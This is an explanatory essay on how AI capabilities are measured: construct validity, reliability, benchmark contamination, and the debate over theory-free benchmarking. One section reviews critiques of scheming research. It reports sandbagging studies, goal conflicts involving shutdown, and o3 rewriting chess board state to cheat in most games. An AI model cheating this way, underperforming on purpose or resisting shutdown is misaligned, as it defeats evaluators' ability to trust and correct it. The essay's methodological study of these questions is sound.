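# Measuring a Chosen AI Capability: How Theory and Experiment Work Together

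## What it means to measure an AI capability

AI evaluation is the practice of finding out what an AI system can do by giving it tasks and scoring the results. Researchers usually do this with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which they give to many systems to compare them. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a new model, and customers use the scores to choose between products. Lawmakers have started to rely on benchmarks too. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, point to Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, which uses benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk, a classification that brings heavier legal duties.

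Most people who read these scores care little about the tasks themselves. They want to know whether a system can reason, write secure software, or work out what another person believes. They take the score as a sign of that ability, though for many benchmarks nobody has shown that it is one.

### From a score to a claim

Suppose a system answers 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, and someone concludes that the system "can reason mathematically". Salaudeen and colleagues use this case to distinguish several things that people often conflate when they talk about AI.

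| Part | What it is | In the olympiad case |
|---|---|---|
| System | Whatever took the test, with its settings and attachments | One version of a language model, under stated conditions |
| Performance | The answers or actions observed on a particular test | 15 correct answers out of 20 |
| Criterion | An outcome that anyone can observe directly | Accuracy on the exercises in a certain linear algebra textbook |
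| Construct | A property that nobody can observe directly and that has to be inferred from behaviour | Mathematical reasoning |
| Inference | The step from the performance to a criterion or a construct | "It solved 15 of 20, so it can reason mathematically" |

A capability is a construct. It is what a system can do across a range of conditions, not how it did on one occasion. A system may succeed once through luck or memory, or fail because the instruction was badly worded.

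A claim about an AI system needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what the tester measured. From the same 15 correct answers, one could claim that the system will also do well on a linear algebra textbook, or that it has reached the mathematical reasoning of a human expert. Salaudeen and colleagues think the textbook claim is reasonable because olympiad problems often draw on related techniques. That premise is doubtful, since students are supposed to be able to solve olympiad problems without university mathematics, but a tester can easily check the claim by giving the system the textbook and counting the correct answers. No such check exists for the claim about expert reasoning. Human reasoning also involves common sense, adaptability and monitoring one's own thinking, and an olympiad score is very little evidence of any of these.

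A claim about a criterion can also rely on a construct. For example, someone may argue that the system solves olympiad problems, therefore reasons mathematically, and therefore will solve the textbook exercises. The conclusion is observable, but the argument is only as good as the claim that the system reasons mathematically.

### Validity and reliability

The standard definition of validity comes from *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a handbook that the American professional bodies AERA, APA and NCME publish jointly. On its definition, a test's scores are valid to the extent that theory and evidence justify reading them in a particular way for a particular purpose. Validity therefore belongs to an interpretation of the scores, and it is a mistake to speak of "the validity of the test". One benchmark may strongly support the claim that model A answers more of these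 problems than model B, but only weakly support the claim that model A reasons better. A new use also needs new evidence. For example, showing that a mathematics test places pupils in the right course does not show that it is fit for judging their teachers. Construct validity, the central notion in what follows, is the degree to which evidence and theory support interpreting a score as a measure of the intended construct.

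Reliability is a different property. It concerns how consistent scores are when the tester repeats the procedure, as *Reliability in Educational Measurement* (2026) explains. Classical test theory, the oldest mathematical treatment, splits an observed score X into a true score T and a random error E:

X = T + E

The reliability of the scores across a group of test takers is then the variance of T divided by the variance of X. If the true scores of a set of systems have a variance of 80 and random error adds 20, reliability is 80/100, or 0.8. The term "true score" is misleading because it means only the average a test taker would get over endless repetitions of the same procedure, whatever that procedure measures.

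Repetition matters for AI because many systems generate their answers partly by chance, so the same question can get different answers, as Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) note in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*. The tester also has to decide whether repeating a test means asking the same 20 questions again or writing 20 new ones of the same sort. A score that stays steady when the same questions are asked again can still change a good deal when the questions are new.

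A test can be highly reliable and still measure the wrong thing. A wrong answer key, for example, distorts every run in the same way, so it reduces validity without affecting reliability. Evaluators often use one language model to grade the answers of another, and the grader may systematically favour an answer because of its position on the page. Truong and Koyejo point out in their textbook *AI Measurement Science* that such a bias can be perfectly consistent and so escape any reliability analysis. Validity does depend on reliability, however, because scores that vary widely at random cannot support much of an interpretation.

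### Two faults of a test

A test may leave out part of the construct. Psychometricians call this problem "construct underrepresentation", and the *Standards* give the example of an anxiety test that records bodily reactions but not thoughts and feelings. Olympiad problems are short, self-contained and certain to have a solution, so they don't test whether someone can find a question worth asking or notice that a question makes no sense as posed, which mathematicians also have to do.

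Test scores may also depend on something outside the construct, a problem called construct-irrelevant variance. A mathematics exam in difficult English lowers the marks of pupils who are still learning the language, regardless of their mathematical ability. In AI tests, such factors can raise or lower scores. Contamination, the presence of test items or close copies in a model's training data, may let a system recall an answer it could not have derived. An auxiliary demand, such as a strict answer format, may make a system lose marks for correct mathematics.

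A test can have this kind of fault for years without it showing in the averages. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), the source of most of this vocabulary, describes a test of skill in interpreting data. Analysis of its items showed that scores also depended heavily on a habit of answering "probably true" rather than "certainly true", regardless of the item.

What counts as irrelevant depends on the construct. Reading a long word problem is an irrelevant difficulty if the claim is about mathematical reasoning in general, but it is part of the skill if the claim is about solving problems as engineers write them down. A test designer also can't always fix one fault without causing the other. Replacing every word problem with bare equations removes the reading, but it also removes the work of turning a situation into mathematics, which many people would count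 as reasoning. No one can tell whether the change improves the test until someone states what the construct includes.

### What theory and experiment contribute

A theory of a capability states what the capability is, what it depends on, and what should be observable if a system has it. It can be simple. Cronbach and Meehl allowed a young construct to rest on a few rough generalisations, as long as these linked it to other constructs and to observable results, in what they called a nomological network, and at least some of the links led to something a researcher could check. An experiment deliberately varies conditions and compares the results with what the theory predicts.

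Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test X that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough for anyone who only wants to predict sweating palms. Claiming that X measures proneness to anxiety takes more evidence, because X might measure academic ambition instead. If it does, frightening students about money should give a different result from frightening them about exams. Cronbach and Meehl then add further imaginary findings. X correlates 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, 0.55 with the amount by which painful electric shocks impair intellectual work, and hardly at all with social class, career aims or values. The near-zero correlations matter as much as the high ones, because a measure of ambition should have correlated with those last three.

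The same procedure applies to mathematics. Suppose a researcher defines mathematical reasoning as reaching a conclusion from stated premises by steps that each follow from earlier ones, and supposes that it depends on keeping track of intermediate results. Accuracy should then fall as problems require more steps, but stay about the same when only the names and the story change. The number of steps is a task demand, a feature of the item that the researcher fixes before testing any system. If the system instead remembers published solutions, accuracy should rise with how widely a problem has circulated and drop when someone changes the numbers. The researcher can write sets of problems that differ in just these respects and see which pattern appears.

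Success would not prove the reading correct, because a construct is, in Cronbach and Meehl's words, "at best adopted, never demonstrated to be 'correct'". Failure is also ambiguous, because the fault may lie in the test or in how the researcher formulated the construct. Still, evidence can now count against the claim. Weidinger and colleagues consider it a mark of any science that researchers can express its theories as testable hypotheses.

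A benchmark can often be useful without anyone settling what it measures, as long as someone has compared its scores with the outcome of interest. Cronbach and Meehl remarked that an employer need not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks if the score on a block test predicts something the employer does care about. Similarly, Salaudeen and colleagues observe that new AI training methods that raise scores on several benchmarks tend to help on new tasks too, so the benchmarks have guided research without agreement on what they measure. This justification is weaker where nobody has compared scores with the outcome. Cronbach and Meehl gave the example of a counsellor who has to forecast how a client will behave in an unfamiliar situation. No correlation exists for that situation, so the counsellor has to rely on what psychologists know about anxiety in general. An evaluator who must judge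 a new model before its release is often in the same position.

### Which system took the test

In a claim about capability, the word "model" could usually refer to any of several systems. A language model on its own is a program that continues text. If it is asked to multiply two twelve-digit numbers, it has to produce the digits itself. If it is connected to a tool that runs computer code, it can write a one-line program to compute the answer. Developers also put filters around the products they sell. If a filter blocks a question about a dangerous pathogen, the product scores zero on that question even if the underlying model would have answered correctly.

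All three results can be accurate, but they support different claims. A claim about what an ordinary customer will get calls for a test of the filtered product, a claim about what a determined wrongdoer could extract calls for a test without the filter, and a claim about arithmetic inside the model calls for a test without the code tool. An adequate description of the system therefore includes the model's version, its instructions and tools, any filters, and the time and number of attempts it had. The issue has grown as developers increasingly deploy models as agents with tools, memory and long-range planning, a trend noted in *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), a research agenda from the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences. Weidinger and colleagues want evaluators to test whole systems in the settings where they are used. They cite a count in which, as of December 2023, fewer than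 6 per cent of generative AI evaluations considered how people interact with the systems.

The description should also include how hard the testers tried to bring out the capability. In capability elicitation, evaluators vary the instructions, tools and other conditions to find out how well a system can do. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) treats elicitation experiments as part of designing an evaluation. Without them, a low score may show only that the system did poorly under one set of conditions.

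### From psychological testing to AI testing

*Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement* recounts that testers in the first half of the twentieth century treated validity as a statistic that measured how well scores on a test predicted scores on some criterion. This worked for selecting recruits or pupils, but it worked poorly for personality, where no outcome could serve as the criterion. Schools, hospitals and firms adopted psychological tests in large numbers around and after the Second World War, and in 1950 the American Psychological Association set up a committee, chaired by Lee Cronbach, to decide what a test's makers should investigate before publishing it.

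The committee distinguished four types of validity. A test has predictive validity if its scores forecast a later outcome, and concurrent validity if they agree with a measure taken at about the same time. It has content validity if its items are a fair sample of the field. The fourth type, construct validity, was new. Paul Meehl and R. C. Challman first formulated it while considering projective techniques, in which a psychologist interprets a person's responses to ambiguous material such as inkblots. Cronbach and Meehl's 1955 paper set out the reasoning in full. AERA, APA and NCME have jointly prepared several editions of the *Standards* since 1966, and the *Standards* now treat validity as a single concept that rests on several types of evidence. Salaudeen and colleagues prefer to keep the types separate, for the practical reason that different claims call for different types. Scholars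 still disagree about what a construct is.

AI researchers could ignore all this for a long time because their claims were modest. They trained a program on part of a dataset, tested it on the rest, and reported how well it handled data of that kind. According to Salaudeen and colleagues, the difficulty began with models that work on many tasks without special training, because trying to predict how such a model will do across so many uses pushes evaluators towards abstractions like reasoning and intelligence. Researchers then adopted the psychologists' vocabulary. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) defines a language model's capability as a construct, a theoretical quantity that nobody can measure directly the way they can measure height. The thesis of another paper is its title: *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires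 Nomological Networks* (2026).

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the AI testing arm of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), now describes the problem in the same terms. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, written for CAISI by Keller, Steed and Bergman, states that many evaluations do not specify precisely what they measured, let alone whether the measurement is valid. Its main example is a claim about "mathematical reasoning" that rests on accuracy at answering maths problems. Its open questions include how evaluators can establish construct validity, whether results carry over to other settings, and how to detect overlap between test items and training data.

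NIST has published practical guidance alongside the questions. Its draft AI 800-2, on automated benchmark evaluations, covers agents as well as language models, and NIST acknowledged when introducing it that such evaluations cannot meet every objective. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) summarises the draft's three stages, the first of which is to define the evaluation's objective and choose benchmarks to suit it. For a companion report on statistics, AI 800-3, NIST tested 22 leading language models on three popular benchmarks to show how evaluators can estimate accuracy and its uncertainty more efficiently. This helps evaluators judge how precise a score is, but the people who make claims based on the score still have to work out what it measures.

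In its 2026 call for research funding applications, Schmidt Sciences asks for evaluations that measure underlying safety properties, predict behaviour after release, and stay informative when developers train their systems to do well on them. It also asks applicants who propose relying on an evaluation for a release decision what evidence would show that the evaluation is not reliable enough for that purpose.

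## Why statistical evidence alone cannot show what a test measures

People usually defend a benchmark with statistics. They report that scores barely change when they rerun the test, that the scores correlate with other tests or predict something of interest, or that an automatic grader agrees with human judges. These checks are useful, but a test can pass all of them and still measure something other than the capability it is named after, because each check compares one set of numbers with another, and people can run it without saying what the capability is.

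### What the usual checks establish

| Check | What a good result establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Random variation is small under the conditions the tester repeated | Whether the score comes from something that recurs in every run, such as a memorised answer |
| Correlation with other tests | The tests share some source of differences between systems | Which source they share |
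| Prediction of an outcome | Scores carry information about that outcome, for systems like those in the study | Why they do, and so whether the link will survive a change in the systems |
| Agreement with human labels | The test or its grader applies the same standard as the people who wrote the labels | Whether that standard captures the capability |

Agreement with human labels cannot show what a test measures either, even though people presumably know what reasoning or honesty is. *The Measurement Revolution?*, by the economists Dell and Rambachan (2026), separates whether a procedure correctly applies a definition from whether the definition captures the concept, two questions that such labels tend to merge. Suppose researchers want to sort newspaper articles by whether they discuss uncertainty about economic policy. They write a rubric, ask people to apply it to a sample, and then ask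 a language model to apply it to the rest. If the rubric wrongly counts every article about a central bank, the people and the model will agree on those articles too. Dell and Rambachan add that a language model can now draft many plausible rubrics for the same concept, each drawing the boundary in a slightly different place. High agreement with human readers under one rubric is no reason to prefer it to the others.

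### Two tests that agree for the wrong reason

Correlation with other tests is the check that people most easily over-read, and a small calculation shows why. Suppose a researcher writes two tests of a model's ability to work out what other people believe. In fact, scores on both tests depend mostly on scale, meaning the amount of data and computation that went into training each model. Let G stand for scale, and put every quantity on a scale with mean 0 and variance 1:

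A = 0.9 G + 0.436 E₁

B = 0.9 G + 0.436 E₂

A and B are the scores on the two tests. E₁ and E₂ stand for everything else that affects each score, and they are independent of G and of each other. Each test has a loading of 0.9 on scale, and the coefficient 0.436 brings the total variance to 1, since 0.9² + 0.436² ≈ 0.81 + 0.19 = 1. Because both variances are 1, the correlation between A and B equals their covariance. A and B share only G, so their correlation is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

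Both tests measure scale. Many researchers would accept their correlation of 0.81 as good evidence that they measure the same thing, but it doesn't show that they measure the ability to work out other people's beliefs. If that ability varies independently of G, E₁ and E₂, its correlation with each test is zero.

Writing more tests of this kind makes the problem worse. Among ten such tests, every pair correlates at 0.81, and the average of the ten correlates at about 0.99 with scale. The researcher then has a very precise measure of scale instead of the intended capability, and the agreement among the tests makes the measure look valid.

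The researcher could expose the problem by comparing only models of equal scale, because the correlation between A and B would then vanish. But the researcher would first have to suspect scale, and the correlations do not show which variables to check. The multitrait-multimethod matrix, which psychologists use to separate agreement about a trait from agreement due to the method of testing, also requires deciding beforehand which traits are distinct. The example is simplified, but a dominant common factor is a real possibility. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, cite recent research that suggests a single general factor in the scores of language models, and they ask how to test for it and measure it.

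### Disagreements that no fact can settle

Suppose two teams each build a test of "reasoning" without defining the word. The first team's test has a correlation of 0.8 with results in mathematics contests. The second team's test has the same correlation with lawyers' ratings of arguments the models wrote. Model P scores higher on the first test and model Q on the second. Both teams have validated their tests by the usual standards, but they disagree about which model reasons better.

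More data will not help, because a larger sample only makes each team surer of its own ranking. Unlike two thermometers that disagree about the same pan of water, the teams can both be right. P does better at what predicts contest results and Q does better at what predicts lawyers' ratings, and no further fact about "reasoning" could decide between the two rankings until someone defines the word. A definition might show that the teams were measuring different capabilities. It might instead show that one of the two criteria is a poor sign of the capability, and the teams could then investigate that.

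*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 language model benchmarks, found that nearly half target phenomena whose definitions are contested or missing, according to *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026). The problem predates conversational language models. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2022) compares benchmarks of "visual understanding" or "language understanding" to a museum in a Sesame Street story that claims to contain everything in the world, but has rooms for only some arbitrary categories and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

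A single set of answers can support different conclusions. Jo and Wilson gave seven open-source language models tasks from two existing benchmarks and analysed the answers under four accounts of what being capable means. Two of these accounts explain answers using a list of separate skills. One list left out world knowledge, so bad film recommendations could only be attributed to weak social reasoning. The other included world knowledge, so some of the same errors were attributed to missing knowledge, and the models scored markedly higher on social reasoning. Jo and Wilson chose the lists themselves as a demonstration and do not claim that either is right. Because the answers were the same in both analyses, the difference in scores came entirely from the assumptions.

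### Why a correlation can fail in the next generation

Models with more training tend to improve at many things at once, so a real capability will usually correlate with scale too. Suppose that the capability T in the earlier example follows this equation, where U is the part of the capability that does not depend on scale:

T = 0.8 G + 0.6 U

Test A still contains nothing of U, yet it correlates with T at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A team that compares the test with an outcome reflecting T will therefore find that the test predicts it well. Suppose developers then stop making their models larger and compete on training methods instead. The new models all have about the same scale, so G no longer varies between them. The remaining differences in A come from E₁ and those in T come from U. Because E₁ and U are independent, the correlation drops from 0.72 to zero, even though the test's questions have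 not changed.

Developers also change the relationship by training for the test, or by training on text that happens to include it. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs for models to fix, was for a time the standard test of coding ability. OpenAI, which had curated it, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. *The Automated Understudy*, an essay on AI benchmarks, quotes the company's audit, which found that all the leading models tested could reproduce the original human fix or specific details of the problem for some tasks. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected how much of it a model had met in training. The audit also found material faults in 59.4 per cent of the problems it examined.

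To deal with this, a team that relies on correlation alone has to recheck the correlation for every generation of models, and the outcomes it needs often arrive after a model's release. With a theory of why the test predicts the outcome, the team can notice a problem earlier. If it believes the test works because the model has to find a fault in unfamiliar code, evidence that models have already seen the code is a reason to doubt the test, even before any prediction fails.

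### The temperature of a cup of tea

Voudouris and colleagues illustrate the general problem with a thought experiment. A group of people want to know the temperature of a cup of tea, but they have no theory of thermal expansion, so they don't know that liquids expand as they warm. They collect things that seem to respond to heat, including several glass tubes of unknown liquids, each with a single mark on it, a piece of chocolate, and two people's hands. They dip each one in the tea and record, yes or no, whether the liquid passes the mark, the chocolate melts, or the person flinches. Five of the eight results are yes, so they announce that the tea has a temperature of 62.5 per cent.

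The number does track heat, since hotter tea will produce more yeses. It would probably pass the usual checks too. A second dip would give about the same result, another collection of tubes and hands would correlate with the first, and the number would predict fairly well whether someone burns their tongue. But it depends on which indicators happen to be in the collection. If a wax that melts at a higher temperature replaces the chocolate, the same tea's score falls to 4 out of 8, or 50 per cent. Once the tea produces eight yeses, the method cannot distinguish it from anything hotter. Nobody can say how much more heat a rise from 50 to 62.5 per cent represents, or how to build a ninth indicator that would extend the range.

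Voudouris and colleagues compare this with a model that scores 62.5 per cent on MATH, a benchmark of 12,500 competition problems. At best, the score estimates how often the model would solve other problems drawn from the same mixture. It does not show whether the model fails because of large numbers, solutions with many steps, or abstract problems. In their view, statistical models that estimate each question's difficulty from the test results have the same limitation if difficulty means only that many systems failed the question.

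The tea-drinkers lack a claim about which property of the indicators changes with heat. With that claim, they could put many marks on one tube, calibrate them against known temperatures, and predict how the tube will behave in hotter liquids. The claim can be crude or even partly false at first. Voudouris and colleagues note that early thermometer makers had mistaken theories of heat and still improved their instruments, because they had stated their assumptions and could revise them.

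### Ape language and research on scheming

In the 1960s and 1970s, several research groups tried to teach language to apes. They collected a great deal of data, but about a loosely defined construct. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) retells the story as a warning to AI researchers. Allen and Beatrix Gardner taught American Sign Language to a young chimpanzee called Washoe, who learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Francine Patterson reported that Koko, a gorilla, had learned over 1,000 signs and combined them to describe new objects. In 1978, Patterson declared that language was no longer unique to humans.

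The psychologist Herbert Terrace had hoped for the same result with his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky. He recorded the sessions, counted Nim's signs, and replayed the videos for hours. They showed that the trainers were unconsciously prompting Nim with signs that suited the situation. As another explanation for the signing, Terrace suggested that the animals had learned that a rapid stream of signs for food or tickling brought the treat sooner. Nim's longest "sentence" had 16 signs, mostly repetitions of "give", "orange", "eat" and "me", with no grammatical structure.

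Summerfield and colleagues blame the error on several things, including hype, researchers' attachment to their animals and a reliance on anecdotes. They suggest that the most important may have been the lack of an adequate theory of what the researchers were looking for. Researchers expected to recognise language when they saw it, and did not say which more mundane explanations they would have to rule out. "Water bird" could be a new compound word or the sign for water followed by the sign for a bird, and more such episodes would not have shown which. Terrace's counts played a large part in correcting the error. He used them to test whether the sequences had syntax or could be explained without it.

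Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute see the same habits in research on scheming, where an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that conflict with those of the people in charge. They argue that many claims rest on anecdotes, studies often lack hypotheses and control conditions, the theoretical motivation is weak, and researchers describe results in stronger terms than the evidence allows. They call for better methods because they take the risk seriously, and they do not argue that scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future models.

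Summerfield and colleagues give examples of how the lack of a theory weakens the data. In a study of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, researchers told models to answer certain questions wrongly, and the models did. The study included a control instruction, but the result could equally mean that models follow instructions. Other experiments give a model two conflicting goals in a sinister story, such as completing its task and allowing a shutdown, and count how often it pursues the worrying one. Summerfield and colleagues suggest a harmless version, in which a model is told to recommend one dessert and then informed that another is better. If it wavers as often as models pursue the worrying goal, the original experiment may have measured confusion over conflicting instructions. Deciding which comparison to run requires a view of what scheming involves beyond picking one goal over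 another.

Summerfield and colleagues are less sceptical when the claim is only about behaviour. In a study of models playing chess against a strong program, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the state of the board in 74 per cent of games, and they accept that this shows frequent cheating. They object to the study's wider definition of a hack, which included unexpected moves, since an unexpected move may just be a bad one. The failure of ape-language research shows how much evidence a field can gather before anyone asks what would count against its claim, though it is not evidence about whether AI systems scheme.

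### The case for benchmarks without a theory

The history of AI benchmarks supports the opposing view. In the late 1980s the US defence research agency DARPA, disappointed by grand promises about AI, began to judge projects by their performance on shared, narrowly defined problems, using data that the programs had not seen. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, trace modern benchmarks to this change. They also describe ImageNet, a benchmark in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 classes. Reported error rates in its annual competition fell from 28.2 per cent in 2010 to 3.57 per cent in 2015, and researchers adopted several important training techniques because these improved the results. Researchers did not need a theory of vision to see that the programs were getting better.

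*Benchmarking Culture* summarizes a conference talk by a researcher with nearly 25 years of experience in machine learning. It describes a field whose practitioners predict outcomes from examples with as few assumptions as possible and convince one another by sharing data and code. On this view, people who demand theory misunderstand how the field makes progress.

Jo and Wilson, who want evaluators to state a theory of capability, answer two versions of the objection. The first is that benchmarks are engineering tools. A developer who tries out dozens of changes a week needs a number that is quick to compute and easy to compare, and can tolerate some ambiguity about its meaning as long as it tracks later performance or the developer's own judgment. Jo and Wilson accept that such benchmarks are legitimate, but reply that the developer has still made assumptions about which differences in scores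 are meaningful and which are noise. Writing these assumptions down need not slow the work, and it makes misreading less likely when someone else uses the number for another purpose.

The second version makes prediction the only goal. If a score forecasts failures in use, safety incidents or customer satisfaction, it hardly matters what the score measures. Cronbach and Meehl's employer with the block test is in this position. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) takes this approach nearly to its limit. Its method, BenchAlign, starts with the answers of 4,364 models to 21,065 questions. It learns how much weight to give each question so that the weighted scores put the models in the same order as a chosen target ranking, and this does not require deciding what any question measures.

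Jo and Wilson agree that clear interpretation should not replace the prediction of real outcomes, which remain the final test. They want both, because an unclear score can hide how a system fails and can make people too confident in scientific claims about progress that rely on it. BenchAlign also shows that a predictive method can shift the question of what a score means to the target it predicts. Its target ranking came from a reward model, a program that scores answers, applied to a set of instruction-following questions. The weights can be only as good as this ranking, so we still have to ask whether it represents what people want from a model.

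The computer scientist Moritz Hardt defends benchmarks differently in his book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), and in an essay of the same title for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. He agrees with most of the critics' complaints. Under statistical theory, researchers should have locked their test data away. They instead put it on the internet and competed over it for years, so benchmarks should have failed. He calls them the mistake that made machine learning, a phrase that Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) repeats in introducing an October interview with him. The magazine summarises his present view as that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but not unfixable.

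He attributes their success to rankings being stable even when scores are not. When researchers rebuilt ImageNet's test set using the original procedure, models did 11 to 14 per cent worse, according to Freiesleben and Zezulka, but the order of the models stayed the same. Researchers then built ImageNot, a collection of noisy web images deliberately made to resemble ImageNet in size but in little else. They trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch and again got the same order. An engineer choosing between designs needs only the order, so the benchmark was useful even though its scores were unreliable as absolute numbers. The eight indicators in the tea experiment would probably also put two cups in the right order.

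Hardt does not think this stability carries over to language models. Developers train them on vast collections of text from the web, so testers do not know which models have seen material like the test. A worse model may score higher because its training included more of that material. Popular benchmarks also combine many tasks into a single ranking, so adding weak models to the comparison can change the order of the leading ones. Measurements support his concern. *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree* (2026) compared the rankings of 61 language models on 24 benchmarks and found an average Kendall's tau of 0.52. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, an average of 0.52 means that two benchmarks typically order about one pair of models in four differently.

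Hardt's preferred remedy is to train every model briefly on the same material for the task before testing it. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) tried a version that needs no separate training data, and found that the rankings on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, agreed much better afterwards. Whether to use this remedy depends on what the test is meant to measure. Hardt asks whether you would prefer the better student who prepared less or the worse student who prepared more. A developer looking for a promising model to build on may want the first, while a customer who will use the model as it comes may want the second. Better agreement between rankings is still only a correlation. Like the 0.81 correlation between the two tests, it shows that the benchmarks share a source of differences between models, but not what that source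 is.

### When empirical validation is enough

The two sides are often talking about different uses of a score. Koyejo, in *Compass and certificate*, calls a benchmark a compass when developers use it to check whether they are heading in the right direction, and a certificate when outsiders use it to judge whether a system is good enough. He argues that the harm from a mistake also differs. A developer misled by a benchmark loses a training cycle but can recover. If an unready system passes a release test, the people who bear the consequences usually had no part in the testing. Koyejo adds that a compass can fail too, for instance when some developers train for the test more than others.

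Empirical validation alone is enough when the claim concerns an observable outcome and the tester has compared scores with that outcome in systems and conditions like those the claim covers. For the simplest claim, that a model will do about as well on new questions of the same kind, Freiesleben and Zezulka list three sufficient conditions: the test questions are independent of the model, drawn at random from one population, and numerous enough. This claim requires little theory of measurement, and a ranking requires even less if only the order matters and it has held up on fresh tests. When the systems change, the tester has to repeat the comparison.

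Stronger claims need more support, even when the data are excellent. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss a 2017 competition in which 160 teams tried to predict how the lives of American teenagers would turn out, using a survey that had followed their families for 15 years. On a scale where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than guessing the average, the best result for any outcome was 0.23. This is good evidence that such models predict poorly from such surveys. It does not establish that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable, a claim about the lives themselves that some were tempted to make. Researchers who later interviewed 40 of the families found that some errors came from things the survey had not recorded. For example, one child had done better at school than predicted because of a strong social network outside her immediate family.

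In some of the most serious cases, evaluators have no outcome to compare test results with. Voudouris and colleagues point out that nobody can ethically ask an AI system to design a virus and then check whether it works. They suggest testing harmless tasks that share the relevant structure with the dangerous one, and extrapolating from how success changes as the tasks become harder. An evaluator who does this has to explain which features make the tasks harder and why the same features would matter for the dangerous task.

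## Defining the capability

Defining a capability starts with the claim that the score will have to support. "Model P is good at mathematics" is too loose to test. The test builder first has to decide whether the claim concerns a criterion, such as marking algebra homework, or a construct, such as reasoning. A claim about reasoning needs a definition of reasoning before anyone can judge whether a set of problems suits it. It helps to ask what decision depends on the score, because people often phrase a claim as a construct when they only need a criterion. A school that wants help with marking algebra homework can check how well the system marks it.

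### From an everyday idea to a definition

For claims that do concern a construct, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, describe how to turn an everyday idea into something a test can measure. They adapt a 2001 scheme by the political scientists Adcock and Collier, and illustrate it with the example of text that demeans social groups.

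| Level | What it is | In the case of demeaning text |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | All the meanings people attach to a word | Every social group and every idea of what demeans one |
| Systematized concept | One explicit definition, with the observable signs that count towards it | Listed patterns of language about a few chosen groups |
| Measurement instruments | The procedures that look for those signs | Annotators, written guidelines and a rule for adding up |
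| Measurements | The results | The number of such patterns in each output |

Getting from the first row to the second takes the most thought. Wallach and colleagues choose to measure text that demeans three groups: women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. They find that a published definition, which mentions "dehumanizing or offensive associations", leaves too much open, so they turn to research in fields such as social psychology and sociolinguistics for patterns that a reader can spot, such as comparing a group to an animal, an object or a disease. They then measure the extent of demeaning text in an output by counting how many times these patterns occur.

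Writing the definition down separately lets people argue about it without reading any code. For example, a person with a disability might object that the definition's list omits a familiar pattern, calling disabled people "inspirational". If a bug instead leaves one pattern out of the total, a programmer can fix the instrument without changing the definition.

Wallach and colleagues think AI researchers often go from an everyday idea to a test without first defining the idea precisely. Two widely used tests of stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, gave crowdworkers only a general description of a stereotype, so the workers had to rely on their own understanding and could disagree about, for example, whether a true generalisation about a group is a stereotype. Tests of mathematical reasoning have the same problem. The MATH paper relates mathematical reasoning to "problem-solving abilities",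 while the paper on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, relates it to AI's potential contributions to mathematical research. A model could be strong in one sense and weak in the other.

A usable definition also needs a list of components, a list of exclusions and a decision on borderline cases. The earlier definition of mathematical reasoning was reaching a conclusion from stated premises by steps that each follow from earlier ones. Its components might be turning a description into quantities, choosing the next step, and keeping track of intermediate results. It excludes recalling a published solution. Borderline cases include a system that tries every whole number up to 1,000 until one fits, one that gets the right answer through an invalid step, and one that writes a program to do the arithmetic. The test builder has to decide whether each of these counts, usually based on the claim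 the test is meant to support. If the claim is about helping engineers, who always have a computer, the program should count.

How a definition treats borderline cases can greatly change a result. For example, AI companies face privacy and copyright complaints when a model reproduces its training data, which researchers call regurgitation. Wallach and colleagues list some of the decisions that a definition of regurgitation requires: whether a passage of 30 tokens counts or only one of 50 (a token is a word or part of a word), whether a translation counts as a near copy, and whether it matters if the text appears only when someone deliberately tries to extract it. Two teams that made these decisions differently could report very different rates for the same model.

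### What kind of thing a capability is

A definition also depends on what kind of thing the builder thinks a capability is. Psychologists and philosophers have given four main answers, and each leads to different requirements for a test.

| Account | What a capability is | What the test builder has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Nomological network | Whatever stands in certain relations to other constructs and to observable results | Write down those relations, including where no relation should appear |
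| Justified interpretation | Whatever people conclude from the scores | Set out each step from score to conclusion and support it with evidence |
| Real attribute | Something that exists in the system and causes its scores | Show that it exists and that differences in it produce differences in scores |
| Disposition | What the system would do under stated conditions | Name the conditions that matter, vary them and record how success changes |

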